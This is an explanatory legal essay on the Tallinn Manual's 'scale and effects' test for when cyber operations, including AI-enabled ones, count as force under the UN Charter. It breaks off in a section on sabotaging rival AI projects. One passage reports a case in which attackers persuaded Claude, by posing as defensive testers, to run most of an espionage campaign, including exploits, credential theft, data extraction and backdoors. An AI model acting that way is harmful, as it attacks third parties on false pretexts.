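# The Tallinn Manual's "scale and effects" test for the use of force, applied to AI-enabled attacks

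## The ban on force and the origin of the test

The Tallinn Manual is a book in which international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind states, but government lawyers use it. Rule 69 of the Manual gives a test for when a cyber operation counts as the kind of force the United Nations Charter forbids. The test compares the operation's "scale and effects", meaning the quantity and kind of its consequences, with those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force.

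The rule dates from 2013. Since then, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), AI has made cyber operations faster and more autonomous, while military systems that rely on AI have become targets with their own weaknesses. How far the test applies to such cases depends on the two Charter articles behind it, and on how the rule came to adopt the phrase "scale and effects" from a 1986 judgment about Central American rebels.

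### Two articles, two thresholds

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Most international lawyers read the closing words as a catch-all that makes force unlawful unless the Charter authorises it. *Computer Network Attack and the Use of Force in International Law* (Schmitt, 1999) explains the two authorisations. The Security Council can approve force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs" until the Council has dealt with the matter.

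The ban in Article 2(4) applies only to states. It covers the acts of an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor if the law attributes those acts to a state, meaning it treats them as the state's own. A criminal gang acting for itself does not violate the ban, though it may break other laws.

Most states that have addressed the question hold that every armed attack is a use of force, but only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. This leaves a gap in which a state has used force unlawfully but its victim may not respond with force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, list what the victim can do instead: retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats), countermeasures, or measures justified by a plea of necessity. The victim can also go to the Security Council. In 1999 Schmitt defended the gap, arguing that the Charter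 gives collective responses priority over unilateral ones and that restraint is prudent when the victim of a computer attack may have trouble identifying the attacker.

The United States does not accept that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Since the years after the 1986 judgment, its government has held that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, and it applies the same view to cyber operations. The response must still be necessary (nothing short of force would stop the attack) and proportionate (it uses no more force than that requires). Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations and call it an outlier. A government that holds this view and classifies an operation as a use of force under Rule 69 also concludes that the victim may respond with force if necessary.

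Operations that fall short of force can still be unlawful. They may violate the target's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its territory and the infrastructure there. They may also violate the principle of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide, for instance by shutting off a political party's online services just before an election. A wronged state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Most of the lawyers who wrote the manual thought that countermeasures must also stay below the level of force.

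### What the Charter left undefined

The Charter does not define force. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending Article 2(4) to economic coercion, and the conference rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2. The argument resumed when the General Assembly drafted its 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations. Most Western states wanted "force" to mean armed force, while most African and Asian states wanted it to include political and economic pressure grave enough to threaten a state's independence. Accounts differ on how this second debate ended. Schmitt wrote in 1999 that it proved impossible to resolve, though the declaration's wording favours the narrow reading, whereas Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) reports that the broader meaning was rejected. Either way, lawyers came to treat bombing, but not sanctions, as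 covered by Article 2(4), and for decades they rarely needed to consider cases in between.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice decided *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court distinguished the gravest forms of force, which are armed attacks, from less grave ones (paragraph 191), and used "scale and effects" to identify an armed attack (paragraph 195). It did not specify how large the scale must be or which effects count. It also held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, but that "the mere supply of funds" did not, although it was unlawful intervention (paragraph 228).

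So a state can use force without carrying out an attack itself. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that the Court treated the arming and training as force in itself, and did not need to attribute the rebels' later fighting to the United States. The manual's commentary applies the same reasoning to cyber operations. A state uses force if it gives an organised group malware and the training to attack another state with it, but not if it only funds a group of activist hackers.

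### Schmitt's argument of 1999

Michael Schmitt, a retired US Air Force lawyer who would later direct the Tallinn project, wrote his article when the subject was still called "computer network attack". He began with the premise that the law classifies coercion by its instrument. A state can pressure another by diplomatic, economic or military means, but Article 2(4) covers only military means. Schmitt argued that other states really care about the consequences, which do not always match the instrument. A small, brief border incursion probably threatens peace less than the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 did, but the law treats only the incursion as force.

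Schmitt explained that the instrument a state uses serves as shorthand for the consequences. Grading consequences means deciding how severe they are, by what measure and for whom, which is much harder than asking whether a state has used its weapons. The shorthand works well enough because armed force usually causes destruction or injury quickly and invites escalation, while economic pressure seldom does physical harm, and its effects appear slowly and are mixed with those of many other causes.

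The shorthand fails for computer attacks because the same technique can temporarily shut down an academic network, burst an oil pipeline, or cut power to a hospital that has no back-up generators. Schmitt thought the case was easy when a state specifically intends an attack to directly cause physical damage or injury. He considered such an attack armed force because a weapon is defined by the harm it does, not by the kinetic energy it releases. Chemical and biological agents release almost none, yet there is little debate that using them is armed force. For the remaining cases, Schmitt relied on *Nicaragua*. If arming and training rebels can be force, then force extends somewhat beyond armed force, and the line must fall somewhere between armed force and economic coercion.

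Schmitt asked how the consequences of armed force typically differ from those of economic and political pressure. He identified six factors: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability and presumptive legitimacy. The last is whether the law permits acts of that type unless some rule forbids them. Applying the factors means judging whether the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a computer attack are more like those of armed force or those of economic and political pressure.

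Schmitt's article applies the method to two examples. In the first, attackers disable a busy air traffic control system in terrible weather and an airliner crashes. Schmitt concluded that this was force, even though nobody touched the aircraft's systems, because the deaths were a severe harm that came quickly, was easy to measure, and would not have happened without the attack. In the second, attackers disrupt a university network to set back military research. Schmitt concluded that this was not force. Nothing breaks and nobody suffers, at least in the short term, and whether the target's army ends up weaker depends on whether the laboratory can regenerate its data, whether other researchers are close to the same result, and whether the project would have received funding.

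Some specialists already preferred to judge operations by severity alone. Schmitt objected that this would create a new standard rather than interpret the existing one, and that states were more likely to accept a test that stayed close to familiar categories. His approach left more unclear cases, and for these he proposed a presumption that the operation was a use of force. He also addressed the concern that more findings of force would mean more retaliation. Only an armed attack permits a forcible response, he argued, and a doubtful use of force would surely not be one. That answer holds only if an armed attack has a higher threshold than a use of force. It fails on the American view, which treats the two thresholds as the same, and the presumption then becomes much more dangerous.

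Later readers often overlook that Schmitt applied the six factors only to the treaty ban in Article 2(4). He read the parallel ban in customary international law (the unwritten law that arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it) as covering only computer attacks that directly injured people or damaged property, because state practice did not yet support a wider ban.

### From Estonia to Rule 69

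After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most international lawyers turned their attention from cyber operations to other conflicts. They returned to the subject after a wave of hostile cyber operations, most of it launched from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member since 2004, in 2007. Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that government lawyers across the alliance were unprepared to say whether this was an armed attack, in which case the members' promise of collective defence would have applied. Cyber operations then accompanied the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia.

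In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, invited independent experts to write a manual, with Schmitt as director. They met in eight three-day plenary sessions between 2010 and 2012 and adopted each rule unanimously. They defined a use of force in one sentence: "A cyber operation constitutes a use of force when its scale and effects are ..." This sentence was Rule 11 in the 2013 edition and became Rule 69 in the second edition of 2017. The commentary on the rule adopts Schmitt's six factors and adds others, such as military character and state involvement. It presents these factors as likely to influence states, not as legal criteria.

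The UN Charter does not define how to measure a use of force, so the experts borrowed the "scale and effects" test that the International Court of Justice had applied to armed attacks. They reasoned that since every armed attack is also a use of force, the same test should serve for both, with a lower threshold for force. Under the commentary, any act that injures people or damages objects is clearly a use of force, but an armed attack requires significant harm. A separate rule on self-defence (Rule 13 in the 2013 edition and Rule 71 in the 2017 edition) keeps the test in its original role. The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons also supports looking at what an operation does rather than how it does it, since it said that the Charter's provisions apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

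### Whether the borrowing is sound

Precedent gives less support for using the test to define force than the manual suggests. In paragraph 195, the Court was distinguishing armed attacks from lesser acts, and did not address where force begins. It addressed that lower boundary in paragraph 228, where it distinguished between kinds of help, treating the supply of weapons and training as force but not the supply of money. Enough money might help a rebel army more than a few crates of rifles, but supplying it still would not be force. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale and effects also determine the lower boundary. Schmitt and Pakkam concede that the test comes from the law of self-defence, not the law on force.

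The wording of Rule 69 is also circular. It defines a cyber use of force by comparison with non-cyber operations that amount to a use of force, but the experts say that term has no authoritative definition. The comparison still works when there is a clear non-cyber counterpart, as when malware wrecks a power plant that a missile could have wrecked. It helps much less when an operation freezes a banking system without causing physical damage.

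States have taken up the test, which counts in its favor. Schmitt and Pakkam report that none has objected to it, that a growing number expressly adopt it, and that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden justify it with the same reasoning as the experts. Schmitt is hardly a neutral source, and the silence of other governments proves little, because only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). But states make this law and ultimately decide what it means, so explicit endorsement by a fair number of them, with no dissent, is a better foundation for Rule 69 than paragraph 195.

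### The manual's standing, and a third edition

The manual has no official status. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* states in its introduction that the experts acted in a personal capacity and that the text does not represent the views of NATO, the Tallinn centre or any state. States had avoided involvement in the first edition, where the rule on force originated, but delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations commented unofficially on drafts of the second. The introduction credits the original rules to the first group of experts alone, although Schmitt and Pakkam write that the second group adopted the rules on force without substantive change.

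The experts agreed that the manual's rules reflect customary international law as it stood in June 2016. To the extent that they are right, that law binds every state, whatever the manual's legal status. The claim is easy to accept for destructive operations but needs more evidence for operations that break nothing. Schmitt had found no customary rule that broad in 1999, and according to the manual's own 2017 introduction, most state practice in cyberspace is classified and public statements of legal opinion are sparse.

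The CCDCOE is revising the manual, with Schmitt again as director, and has invited experts around the world to propose changes to the rules and commentary in light of emerging state practice. The work was in progress by 2022, and a Just Security profile of Marko Milanovic, the project's co-general editor, still described it as ongoing in October 2026. Until Tallinn Manual 3.0 appears, the 2017 text of Rule 69 remains current.

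## How a cyber operation is judged, and where states disagree

Rule 69 gives no method for comparing a cyber operation with non-cyber force, but its commentary, edited by Schmitt, describes eight factors that can guide the comparison. The experts meant these factors to predict how other governments would react. They are not legal conditions, so an operation does not have to satisfy any set number of them.

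### The eight factors

Severity is the most important factor. A government considers how many people died, how large an area the operation hit and how much damage it did there. Physical harm to people or property is enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, unless the harm is trivial. Inconvenience or irritation is never enough. Between these extremes, severity depends on how much the operation affects critical national interests, and on its scope, duration and intensity.

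Immediacy concerns how soon the effects appear and how quickly they fade. When harm develops slowly, states have time to settle the dispute peacefully or prevent the worst of the harm, so the experts expected governments to react more strongly to sudden harm.

Directness concerns the chain of causes between the operation and the harm. An explosion injures people directly, whereas sanctions may take months to do damage, and market forces help determine how much. The more other causes contribute to the harm, the less likely governments are to consider the operation a use of force, though lawyers disagree on how close the link has to be.

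Invasiveness is the degree to which an operation intrudes into the target state or its systems. Breaking into a military system certified to a high security standard is more invasive than exploiting a flaw in a small company's network. The experts advised caution in applying this factor because espionage can be very invasive, yet international law does not prohibit it as such. For example, an agency that disables security software to record keystrokes has intruded deeply but has probably not used force.

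Measurability depends on whether a government can count an operation's effects and separate them from the results of other events. It is easier to show that 40 per cent of servers failed than that public confidence fell. Harm that is hard to count is still harm, so this factor makes sense only as part of a forecast of how states will judge an operation, because governments hesitate to make accusations they cannot document.

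An operation has a military character if armed forces carry it out or are its target. The Tallinn Manual includes this factor because the UN Charter is particularly concerned with military action, and because states have traditionally associated force with armies.

State involvement ranges from operations by a state's own army or intelligence service to those in which it plays a marginal part. The experts suggest asking whether the operation would have happened without the state. This overlaps awkwardly with attribution, a yes-or-no legal question that comes first because Article 2(4) binds only states. Beyond attribution, the factor reflects the expectation that governments will react more strongly when the state's role is close and obvious.

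Presumptive legality rests on the principle that international law permits what it does not forbid. No general rule forbids propaganda, espionage or economic pressure, so governments are less likely to treat cyber operations of these kinds as a use of force. They would ask whether states have usually treated similar acts as force, and whether the operation's means resemble ones they accept.

The list of factors is open-ended. Governments may also consider the political climate, whether the operation looks like a prelude to military action, who the attacker is and what it has done before, and whether the target is critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

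Schmitt and Pakkam explain that severity is the only one of the eight factors that can decide a case alone. Governments weigh the others together, and how much each matters depends on the circumstances. The US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard adopted all eight in their 2022 guidance, which the Lieber Institute quotes, but cautioned that there is "no single formula".

### Stuxnet and a three-day power cut

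Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Observers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged responsibility.

In a hypothetical case for comparison, State A's intelligence service breaks into the control network of State B's electricity grid during mild spring weather and opens the circuit breakers. Two million people lose power for three days. Hospitals run on generators, nobody gets hurt and no equipment breaks. State A then lets the operator restore the supply.

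| Factor | Stuxnet | Three-day power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Physical damage to centrifuges | Serious disruption, but no injury or damage |
| Immediacy | Low: the damage built up over months | High: the power fails at once |
| Directness | High: the malware made the machines damage themselves | High for the outage, lower for lost wages and sales |
| Invasiveness | Very high: a guarded nuclear site | High: the control network of a national grid |
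| Measurability | Moderate: outsiders had to estimate the losses | High for homes and hours, lower for the total cost |
| Military character | Disputed, like the purpose of Iran's nuclear programme | Low: a civilian agency and a civilian target |
| State involvement | Widely suspected, never acknowledged | Certain, by assumption |
| Presumptive legality | Low: states do not accept the wrecking of machinery as ordinary pressure | Unclear: probably unlawful, but with little precedent as force |

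Stuxnet is the easy case because its physical damage decides the question, even though the power cut looks more like force in several rows of the table. The power cut is faster, easier to measure and certainly the work of a state. The experts cited Stuxnet as an example of a cyber operation that amounts to a use of force, but they split on whether it was also an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force. Some thought the damage was grave enough, unless the operation was itself justified as self-defence against an expected attack.

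Severity alone does not settle whether the power cut is a use of force, because the harm is far more than an irritation but is not physical. The other factors therefore matter, and some favor calling it a use of force while others count against it. Since none has a fixed weight, two lawyers could apply the test correctly and reach different conclusions.

The matter would be settled if State A cut the power in a freezing January and people died of cold. When discussing armed attacks, the experts agreed to count all reasonably foreseeable consequences, such as illness from contaminated water after an attack on a purification plant. By the same reasoning, the deaths from cold would be effects of the operation.

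Cyberattacks that cause blackouts are hard to classify. An opinion article in The National (2026) classes the 2015 cyberattacks that cut electricity in Ukraine as armed attacks, along with Stuxnet, but also argues that hacking critical systems can justify a military response only if it causes destruction. These positions are hard to reconcile unless a blackout counts as destruction.

### How much physical damage is enough

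The lower limit for physical harm is also in dispute. The experts treated injury and damage as force unless the harm was trivial, but they did not explain what counts as trivial. The exception probably covers malware that burns out a single office router.

Many governments describe the clear cases as involving more serious harm. In 2021 the United States referred to death, injury or "significant destruction". Schmitt and Pakkam quote Poland's example of "permanent and significant damage" to a power plant and Iran's reference to widespread and grave material damage. *Denmark's Position Paper on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Kjelgaard and Melgaard, 2023) treats injury, death or significant physical damage as force on its face. Slovenia's 2026 position paper sets a lower bar, under which physical damage or injury would ordinarily qualify but minor disruption alone would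 not.

These statements mostly describe clear cases of force, so they do not prove that smaller damage falls outside the ban. Denmark comes closer to excluding smaller damage, since it holds that negligible physical effects would generally not amount even to a violation of sovereignty, a less serious breach than a use of force.

A good argument for a low threshold is that the International Court of Justice recognised forms of force less grave than an armed attack, and little would remain in that category if only major destruction counted as force. The argument against it is that breaking a router would then breach one of the most fundamental rules in the Charter. It could also justify a forcible response under the American view that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defence. A threshold that excludes trivial damage but includes modest damage avoids both problems, though there is no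 agreed figure or description of where it lies.

### Loss of function

In 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave the best-known American statement of the test, which is reproduced in *Use of force*, a page of CCDCOE's online cyber law toolkit. Koh argued that a cyberattack should count as force if it does the kind of "physical damage that dropping a bomb or firing a missile would". His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area and air crashes caused by disabling air traffic control. The hypothetical power cut does not fit this comparison, but Koh also listed context, target and intent as factors to evaluate, which leaves some room for argument.

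In 2019 France went further by not ruling out that a cyber operation without physical effects could be a use of force. It would consider the operation's origin, whether the instigator is military, the extent of the intrusion, the actual or intended effects and the nature of the target. Its examples of possible uses of force include penetrating military systems to compromise French defences, and financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France. The financing example is hard to reconcile with *Nicaragua*, in which the Court held that merely funding the contras was not a use of force.

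Norway's 2021 position comes closest to covering the power cut. Norway said that digital sabotage of a power grid or telecommunications network could amount to force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state. Singapore suggested in the same year that, in limited circumstances, a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure might even be an armed attack, though three days would probably not be long enough.

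Other governments have left the question more open. In 2021, Italy called the classification of mere loss of function "controversial", but acknowledged the argument for including it, which is that societies now depend so heavily on computers that a state can interrupt essential services without breaking anything. The Netherlands compares an operation's scale and effects with those of non-cyber force. It has also noted that there is no international consensus on treating a cyberattack as an armed attack when its consequences are very serious but not physical.

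The 55 members of the African Union agreed in 2024 to compare cyber operations with "a conventional act of violence" case by case. They would judge scale by the duration of an attack, the nature and location of its targets, and the weapons used. They would judge effects by the extent of the damage, but this wording leaves open whether a blackout counts as damage.

CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea also published positions in 2025, with Thailand stressing that an operation can be wrongful without being force. In its 2026 paper, Slovenia accepts that entirely non-physical effects may be force in some circumstances, and treats the deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure as "a valuable indicator". This would help State B's case, but the indicator concerns the choice of target, which shows little about scale.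 A trivial intrusion into a power company would also meet it. Slovenia also notes that states have no agreed definition of critical infrastructure.

Within NATO, 27 of the 32 members had stated a position on the law of cyber operations by early 2026, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the NATO centre in Tallinn compared these positions and found that many allies would weigh severe non-physical consequences, including economic harm. The trend toward considering such harm is fairly clear, but words such as "may" and "could" leave a government free to call a blackout a use of force without committing it to do so.

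### Loss of data

An operation can delete or alter data while leaving every machine working. Governments have explained less clearly how the ban on force applies to such operations. In discussing sovereignty, Denmark distinguishes loss of data from loss of function and says that either may violate sovereignty, depending on its nature, scale and effects. But in discussing force, it looks primarily to physical scale and effects.

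States have a similar disagreement over the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties fight once a conflict has begun. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that some states interpret "attack" narrowly, while others include loss of function and treat essential civilian data as a protected object. Slovenia accepts that a sufficiently devastating loss of function may be an attack, but holds that data are not objects because they are not visible and tangible. It still considers civilian data protected when tampering with them would reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects.

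"Attack" and "use of force" are separate legal terms, so a government's position on one does not commit it to a position on the other. Still, Slovenia's approach to data suggests a sensible way to apply Rule 69. If an attacker changes the blood types in a hospital's records and patients die, the deaths are the effects to compare with those of conventional force. If an attacker erases tax records and nobody is physically harmed, the case is much closer to the power cut, and a government would have to rely on the other factors.

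### Economic harm

In 2019 the Netherlands said it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with "a very serious financial or economic impact" as a use of force. Denmark took a similar view in 2023, giving the example of an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction and causes significant economic damage. Norway is more definite, saying that sabotage of a banking system, or another operation that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation, may violate Article 2(4).

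France goes as far as including "significant physical or economic damage" in its definition of a cyber armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam infer that France must also accept economic harm as a possible use of force, because every armed attack is a use of force. The inference is sound, but France's illustration includes an operation likely both to paralyse whole sectors of the country and to cause many victims. How France would treat financial loss alone is less clear.

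The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether a cyberattack that crashes the New York Stock Exchange would be an armed attack. Some would not call it one because they doubted that financial loss counted as the relevant kind of damage. Others thought the catastrophic effects were enough. The writer in The National sides with the sceptics, arguing that financial damage, however costly, does not justify a military response. That argument concerns self-defence, so someone who accepts it could still consider the operation a use of force below the level of an armed attack.

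The main obstacle to the wider view is that the San Francisco conference rejected economic coercion as a form of force in 1945. Governments that support the wider view can reply that refusing to trade is quite different from erasing a bank's ledgers. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how the attacker causes the loss. These governments generally judge an operation by its effects, regardless of the means, and sanctions could cost a country as much as a banking attack. To treat only the banking attack as force, they have to give weight to the means, through the Manual's factors of invasiveness and presumptive legality.

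### Whether the factors restrain anyone

An open list of factors without weights may let a government reach whatever conclusion it prefers. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined state practice through eleven case studies of cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and found that some states were more interested than others in making the law more certain.

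Schmitt and Pakkam's 2024 survey is more favourable. It found that no state had objected to the test itself or to the idea of weighing several factors. Denmark calls the eight factors "useful reference points", though it acknowledges that few states have endorsed them. Schmitt and Pakkam concede that governments pick from the list and add their own factors, leaving "no consensus recipe". The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) likewise found no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a state's cyberattack is force equivalent to an armed attack.

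The survey does not refute the earlier study, because position papers and conduct after an attack are different kinds of evidence. Governments have published much more since 2018, but accepting a flexible list in principle commits them to little, and they have found it harder to agree on a common text. During the UN talks of 2021–2025, one group of states held that existing law was sufficient, while others, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted new binding rules to fill gaps (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026). After objections to a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, negotiators removed it from the final report of July 2025, according to The National.

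Governments have been even more cautious about accusing one another. Brazil wrote in 2021 that, by general understanding, no state had yet claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on force. If that is right, even Iran had not made the claim about Stuxnet. The CCDCOE found that, as of 2021, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had suggested the operation was a use of force. Many governments avoid the issue by not naming a culprit. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped cyberattacks on its aviation, energy and education sectors, but it did not say who was responsible, and without naming a state it could not allege a breach of Article 2(4).

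The factors are difficult to test as a forecast of how governments will judge an operation, because governments had apparently never made that judgement in public by 2021. They are more useful to a military lawyer reviewing an operation in advance. US Defense Department lawyers ask whether the operation would cause injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine caused it, though the department warned in 2020 that the target state might see the operation differently. This test constrains destructive operations. For a power cut like State A's, the lawyer cannot conclude from the factors that the operation is prohibited, but Norway's published position clearly shows that a victim may treat it as force.

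## Applying the test to AI-run attacks and to sabotage of AI systems

Rule 69 does not mention AI, and the 2017 manual deals only indirectly with software that acts on its own. Several lawyers think this gap matters little because the ban on force covers every kind of weapon. Their argument holds up well for attacks that a state carries out with AI. The test is harder to apply when the target is an AI system, since a state can lose months of work on one without any physical damage.

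### Neutrality between weapons

The Charter's ban on force should cover code that an AI system writes and runs, because under paragraph 39 of the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the Charter's provisions on force apply whatever the weapon. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, cites this passage alongside a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, which recalled that international law, including the Charter, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

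Katie Johnston applies this reasoning to armed attacks in an article for the International Law Studies symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). Johnston describes AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of supplying the reasons on which humans decide. Johnston argues that the law on resorting to force does not depend on how or why anyone made the decision, and that the definition of an armed attack contains no element of fault or intention. It therefore makes no difference whether a human or a machine started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. Using AI cannot make an attack graver either, because gravity means scale and effects. Johnston would keep the thresholds where they are, but accepts that lawyers will have to consider what an "imminent" attack means once AI is involved, and expects the rules on attribution to decide many of the practical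 questions.

Johnston discusses the threshold for self-defence, which is higher than the use-of-force threshold in Rule 69. Most of the argument also applies to Rule 69, since the manual uses scale and effects for both. The point about intention is less certain to apply, because the United States has listed intent among the factors it considers when judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force.

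Autonomous cyberattacks also predate the current debate. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* uses Stuxnet as an example. Its makers built every function into the code in advance because the target plant's computers were not connected to outside networks. The malware then found its targets and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges without live human control. The Tallinn experts applied the ordinary test to it. However, Stuxnet followed fixed instructions, and according to the Australian paper, AI makes unintended effects more likely.

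The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy asked a workshop in November 2025 whether AI changes how international law applies to cyber operations. Klaudia Klonowska reported the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some participants thought AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, because the range of possible effects stays the same. Others warned that the scale and frequency of attacks may soon exceed states' capacity to defend themselves, and that scholars should revisit their legal conclusions as the technology develops. Klonowska concluded that AI makes no qualitative difference that would challenge existing law. The workshop dealt mainly with the law of armed conflict, so the discussion applies to Rule 69 only by analogy.

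The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Rule 69 is a test of degree. If AI lets a state disable 500 hospitals with the staff it once needed to disable five, the same threshold applies, but the operation is much more likely to meet it.

The law applies to AI because it does not distinguish between weapons, but how it applies may still be unclear. Rain Liivoja makes this point about the law of armed conflict in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*. The rules on attacking "objects" apply regardless of technology, yet they became uncertain once digital data became valuable, because their drafters could hardly have foreseen that change.

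### Silence from governments

No state appears to have addressed AI in its published position on the use of force in cyberspace. The Australian paper found that governments generally have no public policy on autonomous cyber tools, and that the American policy on autonomous weapons expressly excludes systems used for cyberspace operations. Jeff Biller, reviewing 2025 in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), similarly found that states kept affirming that the law applies to cyber operations in wartime without saying what its thresholds are.

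The best evidence of what governments would say is therefore indirect. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) lists Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among the states that decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences. A government that does so has little reason to treat an AI-enabled operation differently.

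The institute is preparing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* under Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, and expects the work to continue into 2027. The workshop contributed to the manual's section on cyber operations. The manual is meant for commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield, so it may do little to settle what counts as a use of force in peacetime.

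### An air crash and a spying campaign

Suppose State A's intelligence service tells an AI system to shut down an air traffic control centre in State B. The system finds a flaw in the centre's network, writes code to exploit it and picks a stormy night to switch off the radar and radios. Two airliners collide, killing 300 people.

Severity alone makes this a use of force, as in the air crashes that Schmitt and Koh used as examples. The attack is still comparable to a missile that brings down an airliner, even though an AI system chose the flaw and the timing. AI could make it harder to prove who was responsible, since some malware can now rewrite itself to avoid detection, but the deaths count the same once State B has attributed the attack.

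A real case made public in November 2025 shows the opposite result. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers misused the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group persuaded Claude that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, and extracted private data, which it sorted by intelligence value.

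The campaign was not a use of force. The attackers took data, but nobody reported an injury, a broken machine or an interrupted service, so there was no severe effect to compare with a bombing. The campaign was very invasive, but invasiveness alone does not make spying a use of force. The high degree of automation does not matter either, because the same theft by human hackers would not have been a use of force.

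The strongest reason for doubt is that Claude also created backdoors (hidden ways back into the systems). An attacker who can return to a chemical company's network might do more than copy files. But access is only a capability, and if someone later used a backdoor to cause an explosion, the explosion would be the effect to judge. Until then, a backdoor could at most support the argument that the intrusion was a prelude to military action.

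### Adding small attacks together

Many cyber incidents would fall below the threshold if judged individually. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many observers consider the effects of past cyber operations small and reversible. AI makes it cheaper to run many such operations, which raises the question of whether to judge them separately or together.

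Suppose an AI system working for State A attacks 600 clinics in State B over three months. At each clinic it burns out one $500 network switch, which the staff replace the next day. The loss of one switch is probably trivial, but together the attacks destroy $300,000 of equipment and interrupt medical care across the country. It would be hard to call the same harm trivial if a saboteur had caused it with explosives.

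International law gives some support for adding incidents together, but mostly when the question is whether an armed attack has occurred. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered whether a series of incidents was an armed attack on the United States, "even taken cumulatively". It held that they were not, but it did not reject counting them together. The Tallinn experts agreed that smaller cyber incidents can form a composite armed attack if they are related, come from the same attacker or from attackers acting in concert, and together reach the required scale. Neither the Court nor the experts were deciding whether acts that fall short of force can add up to force.

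Konchak (2021) goes further in *Cold War and Peace*, arguing that the law must treat a great power's systematic military campaign against several states as a single, continuing armed attack. Konchak was not writing about cyber operations and was proposing what the law should recognise, so the article is weak evidence of what the law already recognises.

Even if the effects of small attacks can be added together, the total includes only the kinds of effect that a government counts. If the AI system in the example only took each clinic offline for a day and burned nothing out, a government that counts only physical damage would find none in the 600 outages. The total would matter a great deal to Norway, which asks whether digital sabotage severely disrupts the functioning of the state. The dispute over adding small attacks therefore depends partly on the older dispute over whether loss of function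 counts.

AI affects the three conditions differently. If State A gives a single instruction and the system attacks all 600 clinics, the incidents are plainly related, and it may be more natural to call them one operation than a series. But if the system writes different code for each clinic, State B may never discover that the incidents share an author. In that case, it could not prove the facts on which its otherwise good legal argument depends.

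Adding incidents together could also let a government collect minor grievances for years and then present them as one large attack when it wanted to retaliate. The law of self-defence partly guards against this. Roscini explains that force used well after an attack has ended is an unlawful reprisal if no further attacks are reasonably foreseeable. But lawyers generally accept that the victim of a continuing campaign may use force to prevent the next attack. The requirement that incidents be related is therefore worth keeping strict.

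### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

AI systems can also be the targets of an operation. The best-known proposal for attacking them is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and recommends that states maintain it deliberately.

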